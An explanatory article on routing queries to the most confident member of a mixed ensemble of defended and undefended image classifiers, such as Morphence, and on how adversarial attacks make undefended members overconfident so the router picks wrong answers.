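# Routing queries to the most confident model in an ensemble, and how adversarial inputs defeat it

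## What are adversarial examples, and why keep defended and undefended models in one pool?

An ensemble is a group of machine-learning models that all do the same task. One simple way to run an ensemble is to answer each query with the output of the most confident model. Some defences against adversarial examples work this way. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. These defences keep a pool in which some models have had special training against such inputs (the defended members) and others have had none (the undefended members). A scheduler, or router, compares the members' confidences and returns the most confident member's answer. This rule works well on clean queries, meaning inputs that nobody has tampered with. It can choose the wrong members on adversarial examples, because an undefended model often outputs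 its highest confidence when an attack has fooled it. The best-documented case is an image-classification system called Morphence.

### Classifiers and confidence

A classifier takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input $x$ is a long row of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour channel. A neural network turns these into one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

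$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{z_j}}$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual convention of treating $p_i$ as the probability that the input belongs to class $i$ and returning the class with the largest $p_i$ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. That largest probability is the model's confidence. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities the confidence margin in *MixedNUTS*.

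Suppose a network gives an image the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Softmax turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is cat, with a confidence of 0.84 and a margin of 0.73. If all three logits are doubled, the answer is still cat, but the confidence rises to 0.98. Two networks can therefore agree on every label but differ a lot in confidence, and $p_i$ isn't necessarily the chance of being right, even though it's called a probability. Softmax produces numbers that add up to 1 for any input, including pure noise.

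### How small is a small change?

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, which a classifier $f$ gets right. An adversarial example is an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) also requires the change to preserve the input's meaning, which for an image means a person should still see the same thing.

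Researchers measure the size of $\delta$ in several ways. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. Most results on mixed pools use $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single value. Under an $L_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$, the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

Accuracy under attack means little without the dataset and the bound $\epsilon$, because the usual bound varies between datasets. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. This is the standard bound for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the usual bound is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps. MNIST can tolerate this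 larger bound because its digits are nearly pure black and white. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so a reader can still tell ink from background. At a bound of 0.5, black and white pixels can reach the same grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that any larger bound lets an attacker turn every image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

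*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a 3% change can fool a model because many small shifts add up when they all push its score in the same direction. Suppose a model computes a score $w \cdot x$ from $n$ input values, and the weights have average size $m$. If an attacker shifts each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so $n$ is 3,072, and with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the score rises by about $96m$. Shifting a single value by the same amount would change the score by only about 0.03 times that value's weight.

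### Four attacks

Finding a good $\delta$ is an optimisation problem. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each value whether raising it would raise the loss, and then moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

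$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the permitted box after each one. It usually starts from a random point in the box. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that a gradient-based attacker won't do much better.

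The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that is just enough to make the model output a wrong class chosen by the attacker. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or below exactly when the model outputs that class, and it searches for the smallest weight $c$ for which the attack succeeds. The attacker can also require the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by a chosen amount, which matters a great deal for routing by confidence because it lets the attacker make the model confident in its mistake.

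SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an older optimisation method that needs no gradient. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned it into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attack makes two versions of the image, one with a random pattern of small ups and downs added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the model's outputs. Averaged over many patterns, the differences approximate the gradient from queries alone.

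*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports results under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner at 8/255, and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, weights included. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner assume this in their basic form. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, which is enough for SPSA.

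An attacker without access to the target can compute an adversarial example on another model and hope that it also works on the target. The success of this transfer attack depends heavily on which model the attacker starts from. Mądry and colleagues tested a defended CIFAR-10 network that scores 87.3% on clean images. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack cut accuracy to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained defended copy, but only to 86.0% when computed on an undefended copy. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that transfer on MNIST was also stronger in one direction. Examples computed on an undefended network produced a 19.6% error rate on its defended counterpart, while examples computed on the defended network produced a 40.9% error rate on the undefended one.

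This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put both kinds of model in one pool, but it can mislead, since a defence can look strong simply because the test used the wrong source model. The remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the whole defence, including any detector or scheduler in front of the models. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attacks, the accuracy of one defence, a denoiser that cleans up ImageNet photographs before classification, fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, has milder cases. One entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluators added attacks transferred from the model on which its designers had built it. Measured accuracy under attack reflects only the attacks that somebody has tried, so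 the true figure can be lower.

### Adversarial training and its price

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to do well on the altered images. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training.

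The protection a network gains from adversarial training depends on which attack generates the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$ learned to handle only FGSM and had no resistance to PGD.

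Defended models are less accurate on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of clean images correctly with normal training, but only 87.3% when defended. This is partly because a defended classifier has to put a whole box around each training image on the right side of its boundary, instead of just the image itself, and that takes a more complicated boundary. Small networks can't represent such a boundary, and some of those in the same experiments output one class for every image.

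Years of further work have shrunk this gap without closing it. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, which make a convenient pair:

| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Defended, with 20 million synthetic training images | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The top entry on the board, a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% under attack.

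The comparison behind the 2.3-point gap favours adversarial training, because the defended model had millions of extra images and the undefended one did not. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models with that of undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models trailed undefended models of matching architecture by 7.59 points on average, and the ten most robust trailed the best undefended model of any architecture by 5.85. Bunzel had to match about half of the 186 models to a related architecture instead of the same one, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches alone give a slightly larger gap of 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the matched gap is 17.47 points. A good recent defence therefore probably lowers clean accuracy by a few points on an easy dataset and by much more on a hard one.

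### Why mix the two

Most services get mostly clean queries, so a defended model's lower accuracy on them affects nearly every user, while its robustness helps only when someone attacks. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason companies rarely deploy defended models.

If every query came correctly labeled as "attacked" or "clean", the conflict would disappear, because clean queries would go to the undefended model and attacked ones to the defended model. Suppose one query in ten is adversarial, and each attack is as effective as AutoAttack is against whichever model answers. For the pair in the table, the undefended model alone gets 85.3% of all queries right, because it fails on every attacked one. The defended model alone gets 89.9%, and the pair with perfect labels gets 92.0%.

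Attackers don't label their queries, so the scheduler has to infer which ones are attacked, and a mixed pool is worth keeping only if the routing is accurate enough. Sending a clean query to the defended model loses 2.3 points of expected accuracy, while sending an attacked query to the undefended model loses 67.3. In the example above, even if every clean query goes to the right model, the pair is less accurate than the defended model alone once about 31% of attacked queries go to the undefended one. If half of them do, the pair's accuracy is 88.7%. The 31% threshold would be higher if the gap in clean accuracy were wider, and lower if attacks were more frequent.

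One way to use several models without routing is to average their output probabilities, as the mixed classifiers of Bai and colleagues do with one accurate model and one robust model. Another is to let the models vote and return the most common label, but in a pool of three undefended and two defended members, if an attack pushes all three undefended members to the same wrong label, that label gets the most votes. Routing selects one member for each query and returns only its answer. Of these methods, only routing could reach the full 92.0% in the example, because it can use the better model's output unchanged on each kind of query. However, if it selects the wrong member, the other members' outputs can't correct the error. Amich and colleagues chose selection over voting and random choice for Morphence-2.0, and used the members' own confidence in place of the missing label.

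## How does a scheduler pick the most confident model?

The most-confident rule comes from the first version of *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021). A model that never changes is vulnerable because an attacker can probe it for as long as necessary, and an adversarial example that works once will keep working. Morphence counters this with a moving target defence, an idea from network security, where defenders keep changing details such as port numbers and memory addresses so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It uses a pool of different models instead of one, and replaces the whole pool at intervals.

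### Building the pool

Every member of the pool starts as a copy of one base model, an undefended network. The experiments used pools of ten ($n = 10$). The base models were small convolutional networks that correctly classified 99.72% of clean MNIST images and 83.63% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Morphence first adds random noise to every weight in each copy. It draws the noise $u$ from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which has the density

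$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, e^{-|u|/\lambda}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ is the average size of the change to a weight. Amich and Eshete set it to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't rebuild the exact copies, because the noise is random.

The noise also makes the copies less accurate, so Morphence retrains each one on its own version of the training set, with the images shifted or rotated by random amounts. Retraining them all on the original data would pull them back towards the base model. If a copy still falls too far short of the base model's accuracy, Morphence starts again with a smaller $\lambda$.

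The separate training sets are meant to stop one adversarial example from fooling the whole pool, but they help only a little. In a test with no defended members, a CIFAR-10 example made with FGSM that fooled one member also fooled another 86% of the time, compared with 95% when all the members retrained on the same data.

Finally, Morphence adversarially trains $p$ of the $n$ copies on a mix of clean and attacked images. The attacks are PGD and, for MNIST only, Carlini-Wagner. The perturbation bound for this training is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, about sixteen times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. If one of these copies loses too much accuracy on clean images, Morphence retrains it on clean images until its accuracy recovers. The published algorithm doesn't then remeasure the copy's robustness, though the extra clean training could reduce it.

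### Why harden only some of the copies?

Amich and Eshete considered two simpler plans. They could have adversarially trained the base model before copying it, which takes little compute because it happens only once, or adversarially trained all $n$ copies. Either way, no member would keep the base model's accuracy on clean images. When they adversarially trained the base models, clean accuracy fell by 2.55 points on MNIST and by 8.26 points, to 75.37%, on CIFAR-10. A fully defended CIFAR-10 pool with the same loss would misclassify about one more clean image in twelve.

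Hardening every member would also make them more alike. In pools of four, adversarial examples transferred least between members when two were defended on MNIST, or three on CIFAR-10, and transferred more when all four were defended. According to the instructions from um-dsp, the GitHub account hosting the code, generating and retraining the defended models takes up to several hours.

There is no formula for the best $p$. Amich and Eshete tried every value in pools of four and settled on three defended members as a reasonable compromise. In pools of ten, they used five defended members on MNIST and either eight or nine on CIFAR-10.

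### The rule itself

*Morphence* gives the scheduling rule as

$$\arg\max\{f_s^{(1)}(x), \dots, f_s^{(n)}(x)\},$$

where $f_s^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th member. This is loosely written. Each $f_s^{(i)}(x)$ is a whole list of class probabilities, and a set of lists has no largest element. Even if it had one, the argmax would be the number of a member, when the user wants a label. The accompanying text makes the intended rule clear enough. Write $p_k^{(i)}(x)$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to class $k$. The scheduler then does the following:

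1. It runs all $n$ members on $x$.
2. It finds each member's confidence, $c_i(x) = \max_k p_k^{(i)}(x)$.
3. It selects the member with the highest confidence, $i^* = \arg\max_i c_i(x)$.
4. It returns that member's label, $\arg\max_k p_k^{(i^*)}(x)$.

In effect, the scheduler puts all the probabilities in one table, with a row for each member and a column for each class, and returns the label of the column containing the largest number. This first version compares all the members for every input. Amich and colleagues later added a detector before this step in Morphence-2.0.

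Here is an invented example with four members:

| Member | Clean photo of a cat | Same photo after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended A | cat, 0.98 | dog, 0.97 |
| Undefended B | cat, 0.95 | cat, 0.58 |
| Defended C | cat, 0.72 | cat, 0.70 |
| Defended D | dog, 0.51 | cat, 0.66 |

On the clean photo, the scheduler returns A's answer, "cat", so D's mistake doesn't affect the result. The scheduler ignores whether members agree, so on the attacked photo it again returns A's answer, which is now "dog", even though the other three members are right.

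The rule takes a lot of compute, because the scheduler has to run all ten networks in a pool of ten to produce one answer. It can't safely stop early, since the last network might be the most confident.

All the randomness is in the pool's construction, so while a pool is in service, the scheduler always sends the same image to the same member, and the image gets the same label. Amich and Eshete accept that an outsider who guesses the pool size could work out which member answers which queries by watching enough predictions, and that the pool then becomes a fixed target. An attacker may not need to know which member answers, because the pool behaves like one fixed classifier from outside, and a black-box attack such as SPSA needs only its outputs.

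### Other ways to choose

Amich and Eshete reject random choice because it doesn't reliably pick a suitable member, and majority voting because defended members may misclassify clean queries. Both objections are reasonable for clean queries. In the CIFAR-10 pool with nine defended members, a uniform random choice would send nine in ten clean queries to a defended member. If the members were as accurate as the single models above, random choice would get about 76% of clean images right, compared with the 82.65% Amich and Eshete measured under the most-confident rule. In a majority vote, the defended members' outputs would nearly always determine the result.

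On an adversarial query, though, the defender wants the vote to follow the defended members. The main evaluation compares Morphence with single fixed models, not with the same pool under a vote, so it can't show which rule is better overall.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019) did use a vote in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. Their system also adds noise to copies of a base model and retrains them, but it doesn't use adversarial training. It returns the most common label, and if too few models agree, it flags the input as adversarial and can pass it to a person to classify. Running the models one at a time and stopping once enough agree cut computing time by a factor of up to five.

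Voting worked in their tests because the attacks transferred poorly. Carlini-Wagner examples computed on the base model fooled a newly trained network only 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the networks that failed tended to give different wrong labels. These examples came from the weakest version of the attack, which minimizes the change to the input without optimizing for high confidence. A vote among undefended members would do much worse against examples like the FGSM ones in Morphence, which transferred 86% of the time.

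Another approach is to choose at random, but with carefully chosen odds. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, find the odds by treating the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and responds. "Bayesian" here means that the first player doesn't know which type of opponent it faces, in this case an ordinary user or an attacker. Let $q_i$ be the probability of picking network $i$, $A_i$ its clean accuracy in per cent, $e_{i,u}$ the percentage of images on which attack $u$ fools it, and $\alpha$ the probability that a user is an attacker. The defender solves

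$$\max_q \; (1-\alpha)\sum_i q_i A_i + \alpha \sum_i q_i\,(100 - e_{i,u^*}), \qquad u^* = \arg\max_u \sum_i q_i\, e_{i,u}.$$

The attacker knows the odds and picks the attack $u^*$ that does the most damage given those odds. In a test with three undefended MNIST networks and only adversarial queries, the best odds were 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5%, and the pool misclassified about 70% of images, compared with 76% under equal odds.

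Choosing a network at random with equal odds can even be worse than using a single network. When Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the three networks, the strongest attack fooled them 20%, 10% and 40% of the time. A uniform choice would therefore fail on about 23% of images, while the first network alone never failed on more than 20% under any of the attacks. These rates come from only 20 test images, so the exact gap means little, but random choice still uses the weak networks as often as the strong ones.

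Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, apply the same kind of game to small devices such as cameras. They adversarially train one large network, then train six small networks to imitate its outputs, with a penalty that discourages them from sharing the same weaknesses. A controller picks one device for each query, using probabilities from the game. The design assumes a black-box attacker who tries several substitute models and keeps the one whose examples transfer best. The choice of substitute greatly affects accuracy. One of the small networks classified 56.73% of images correctly when the PGD examples came from a different architecture, but only 25.92% when they came from its own architecture.

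Amich and Eshete object that every small network in this scheme inherits the accuracy loss of the adversarially trained one. Qian and colleagues' results don't support this very well, because their small networks were slightly more accurate on clean images than the same architectures trained normally.

Unlike Morphence, MTDeep and EI-MTD set the odds of choosing each model before a query arrives and don't look at the query when choosing. They need to run only one network per query, and an attacker can't influence the choice by altering the image. But the odds are the same for clean and adversarial queries, so the scheduler can't send each kind to the models that handle it best. In the earlier example of two CIFAR-10 models, any fixed odds would give an accuracy between those of the two models. Only a scheduler that takes the query into account can beat both. The most-confident rule does so,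 but during an attack it bases its choice on an input the attacker has altered.

### Replacing the pool

Morphence retires a pool after it has answered a fixed number of queries, $Q_{max}$, and brings in a fresh one from a reserve. The reserve must never run out. Suppose it holds $K$ pools, each query takes time $T_q$, and building a new pool takes time $T_n$. The reserve lasts for $K Q_{max}$ queries, so Amich and Eshete require

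$$K \cdot Q_{max} \cdot T_q > T_n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q_{max} > \frac{T_n}{K\,T_q}.$$

A smaller budget is better for security because it gives an attacker less time with each pool. Suppose a pool takes three hours to build, a query takes 0.05 seconds, and queries arrive without a break. With five pools in reserve, the budget must exceed 43,200 queries for the reserve to last until the first replacement is ready. With one pool in reserve, the minimum rises to 216,000. Even a defender who starts with five pools will have nearly used them up by the time the first replacement is ready. In the long run, a pool therefore has to last as long as it takes to build another, unless the defender builds several at once or traffic is light. Amich and Eshete used a budget of 1,000 in their experiments, but they chose it to spread 5,000 test images over five ready-made pools.

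They tested renewal by running SPSA against the first pool and then trying the successful examples on the next four pools. About 87% of the examples stopped working on MNIST, but only about 21% did on CIFAR-10. It isn't surprising that many still worked, since every new pool comes from the same base model.

Renewing the pool can't correct a wrong routing decision. It makes old adversarial examples obsolete, but the new pool has the same scheduler and the same mix of defended and undefended members. An attack that makes undefended members overconfident in one pool will probably do the same in the next. An attacker who computes a fresh example on the base model needs nothing learned from an earlier pool.

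### What the rule assumes

The most-confident rule is a good one if the member most confident about an input is also the one most likely to be right about it. In symbols, for every other member $j$,

$$\Pr[\text{member } i^* \text{ is right about } x] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{member } j \text{ is right about } x].$$

For this to hold, the confidences must be comparable across members, but they don't have to be accurate as probabilities. A member could have a confidence of 0.99 and be right 80% of the time, so long as no less confident member did better. Nothing in Morphence's construction makes the confidences comparable, since it checks each copy's accuracy but not its confidence. A member that produces larger logits could therefore be picked for more queries without being any better.

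Amich and Eshete justify the rule by the diversity of the pool. They argue that the undefended members are trained to be more confident on clean inputs, while the defended members are much more accurate on adversarial ones. But the scheduler compares confidence and can't measure accuracy, so the rule works on an adversarial query only if a defended member with the right answer is more confident than every undefended member the attack has fooled. Even in the CIFAR-10 pool, which has nine defended members and one undefended member, the undefended member can be the most confident.

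## Why do undefended models look most confident on adversarial inputs?

The router often picks an undefended model because common attacks keep raising that model's confidence in the wrong label after its prediction has changed. Adversarial training also tends to make defended models less confident, on both clean and attacked inputs. The router compares the models' confidence scores as if they were on the same scale.

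### What an attack does after the label flips

Attacks such as PGD usually raise the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$. If the true class and one wrong class are far ahead of the others, the label flips when $p_y$ drops below one half, where the loss is about 0.69. But the loss has no upper limit, and it keeps rising as $p_y$ falls, to 4.6 at 0.01 and 11.5 at 0.00001. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps without checking the label, so if the label flips on the third of twenty steps, the other seventeen go toward raising the model's confidence in a wrong class.

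Most of this pressure falls on a single wrong class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq y.$$

Raising the loss therefore means lowering the true class's logit and raising each wrong logit in proportion to its current probability. A wrong class with probability 0.60 gets sixty times the weight of one with probability 0.01, and its weight grows as its probability rises. An attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, so a real attack follows this pattern roughly.

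Softmax then turns a large enough lead in logits into near certainty. If one class leads a single rival by $d$ logits and the other classes are negligible, the leading class has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. That is 0.88 for a lead of 2, 0.993 for a lead of 5 and 0.99995 for a lead of 10.

The size of the lead the attack can build within the bound $\epsilon$ depends on the network. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, reports that undefended networks are much less smooth than defended ones of the same architecture, which means that a small change to the image can change their outputs more. This is probably why attacks get so far past the boundary on undefended networks, but the paper doesn't test that link.

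*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the same effect in a defence that flags inputs on which a model is unusually confident. The defence could detect PGD examples because the attack maximises the quantity that the defence measured.

### Why defended models are less confident

Most of the defended CIFAR-10 models in the *RobustBench* paper were underconfident on clean images, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. The defended models' expected calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the undefended model. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Only one defended model, which Ding and colleagues had trained to maximise its margin, was overconfident.

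The likely reason is the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The loss is 9.2 when a model gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, but only 1.2 when it gives 0.3. An undefended network can fit almost every training image, so it can keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger. A defended network trains on attacked images and still gets many of them wrong, so large logits would raise its loss. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

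### A three-class example

Take one image of a cat and two models that choose between cat, dog and frog. The logits are invented.

| Image | Model | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Undefended | (9, 1, 0) | cat | 0.9995 |
| Clean | Defended | (3, 1, 0.2) | cat | 0.84 |
| Attacked | Undefended | (1, 12, 0) | dog | 0.99998 |
| Attacked | Defended | (2, 1, 0.2) | cat | 0.65 |

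The rule picks the undefended model for both images. The defender intended this for the clean image, but for the attacked image the rule returns the wrong label even though the defended model predicts the right one.

The gap in confidence that makes clean routing work also makes adversarial routing fail. Write $u$ for the undefended model's confidence and $d$ for the defended model's. Correct routing requires $u_{\text{clean}} > d_{\text{clean}}$ and $d_{\text{adv}} > u_{\text{adv}}$. But if the attack doesn't lower $u$ and doesn't raise $d$, then correct clean routing implies

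$$u_{\text{adv}} \ge u_{\text{clean}} > d_{\text{clean}} \ge d_{\text{adv}},$$

so the attacked image goes to the undefended model.

Making the defended model more confident on every input doesn't help here. Its logits would have to be about 10.7 times larger for the router to choose it on the attacked image, but at about 3.9 times larger, the router already chooses it over the undefended model on the clean image. The chain of inequalities depends on the attack leaving $u$ at least as high as before. If an attack lowers $u$ a little, routing can still fail, but some rescaling may fix it.

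### What Grabinski and colleagues measured

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) makes the largest direct comparison. It compares 71 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with an undefended model of the same architecture. Some of the defended models had extra training data, but none of the undefended ones did, so those pairs differ in more than adversarial training.

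They recorded each model's confidence on clean images, under PGD and under Squares, a black-box attack that makes random changes within a fixed budget until the label flips. Their measure of overconfidence is a model's average confidence when it is wrong,

$$o(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,\text{confidence} \mid \text{the answer is wrong}\,].$$

The defended models were consistently less overconfident than the undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the undefended models were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, and under PGD they were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

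Grabinski and colleagues' calibration figures are harder to interpret, though the result about overconfidence doesn't depend on them. They report a mean calibration error of 0.67 for undefended models and 0.19 for defended ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, and 0.68 and 0.27 under PGD. The 0.67 looks wrong, or at least not comparable with other work, because a network that gets 95% of images right with a confidence near 1 has a calibration error of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 in the *RobustBench* paper. They also note that defended models aren't always better calibrated on clean data, and that the measure is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%.

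The appendix to the same paper reports a more useful measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD | Squares |
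|---|---|---|---|
| PRN-18, undefended | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PRN-18, defended | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, defended | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On clean images, an undefended network's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Under PGD it is worse than useless.

These experiments never put defended and undefended models in one pool, so the share of queries that go to the wrong members has to come from work on Morphence itself. The experiments also differ from routing because each defended model faced a PGD attack computed on itself. An attack computed on an undefended member and transferred to the defended members would probably disturb them less and leave them more confident than these tests suggest.

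Even so, the defended members would often lose. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, seven of them with adversarial training, and measured average confidence on clean images that each network got right and on AutoAttack images that it got wrong:

| Training | Clean, right | Attacked, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.00% | 97.89% |
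| FGSM with a new pooling layer | 98.84% | 70.98% |
| Robustness library | 95.22% | 78.91% |
| FGSM with early stopping | 90.50% | 84.26% |
| AWP | 88.83% | 37.98% |
| PGD | 56.58% | 75.00% |
| TRADES | 53.94% | 50.46% |
| MART | 24.44% | 50.17% |

When fooled, the undefended network has an average confidence of 97.89%, which is higher than the average confidence of six of the seven defended networks on clean images. If individual images behave like these averages, the undefended network would usually be more confident than those six even if an attack had no effect on them.

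The results in the table also depend heavily on the training method. The PGD and MART networks were more confident in their attacked mistakes than in their correct clean answers. But Bai and colleagues found that a range of recent defended models had larger confidence margins when right than when wrong, on both clean and attacked images. MixedNUTS relies on this difference. The PGD and MART results may partly reflect poor training runs, since the MART network classified only 55.49% of clean images correctly. Bai and colleagues report that undefended models misclassify attacked images with margins very close to 1, sometimes larger than their margins on correctly classified clean images.

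A later study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), complicates the claim about calibration but not the one about overconfidence. It compared 326 ImageNet models on nine measures. Among eleven matched pairs, the defended models had a slightly higher calibration error than the undefended ones, 0.0068 against 0.0056, though the evidence for a difference was weak ($p < 0.2$). Across all the models, the study found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration. But it measured calibration on clean images, and calibration error doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. An underconfident defended model and an overconfident undefended one could have the same calibration error, and the scheduler would still favour the undefended one.

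### Why taking the maximum makes it worse

Confidence also varies between models for reasons unrelated to robustness. Four of the CIFAR-10 models that Grabinski and colleagues tested, two defended and two undefended, were much less confident than the rest. The four used only two designs, one that normalises the network's features and final weights and one that combines three networks. The most-confident rule would almost never select one of these models from a pool, however accurate it was.

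A defended model can also be the most confident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested text classifiers and found that normalising gradients during training made them extremely confident, including some that had also had adversarial training. This confidence disrupted the search for adversarial examples, so the models appeared to gain two to three times as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training gives, but they were still vulnerable. A scheduler would favour such a model on nearly every query, and a standard robustness test might not reveal its vulnerability.

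Choosing the most confident member lets a single confidently wrong model decide the answer. Suppose each undefended member has a 30% chance of making a mistake with higher confidence than any defended member. With one undefended member, the rule returns a wrong answer on 30% of adversarial queries. With five, as in Morphence's MNIST pool, the share rises to $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, if the members fail independently, but stays at 30% if they always fail together. Adversarial examples often transfer between members, so the real figure would probably be between the two.

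The problem of combining raw scores is older than adversarial examples. Duin (2002), in *The Combining Classifier*, called fixed combining rules almost always suboptimal and noted that the members' outputs can first be calibrated on training data.

Comparing calibrated confidences can work well when nobody has chosen the input to mislead. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) pairs a standard model with one designed for natural changes in the data, such as photographs from a new source. After calibration on ordinary data, the second model was usually more confident and more accurate on the changed data, as the most-confident rule requires. Adversarial inputs are different because they are designed to mislead confidence, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out.

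### Attacks that produce less confidence

Some attacks, such as the basic Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that flips the label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that the resulting examples lie very close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied.

In the three-class example, such an attack might give the undefended model the logits (5, 5.1, 0). It would answer "dog" with a confidence of 0.52, and the defended model's "cat" would win at 0.65. The rule would work here, but it offers little protection because an attacker who knows about the scheduler can set the Carlini-Wagner attack to produce a larger lead. A lead of 0.7 logits would raise the undefended model's confidence to 0.67, enough to win, and a lead of 1.7 would beat even the defended model's confidence on the clean image.

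Squares, as Grabinski and colleagues describe it, also stops when the label flips. This may be why the undefended networks' confidence stayed informative under Squares, with AUC values of 0.83 and 0.91. Grabinski and colleagues instead think defended models overfit to the kind of attack used in their training, because their advantage in spotting errors largely disappears under an unfamiliar one. On the two CIFAR datasets, undefended models matched or beat defended ones in accuracy under Squares. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them, because Squares is unfamiliar to the defended models and also stops at a different point than PGD.

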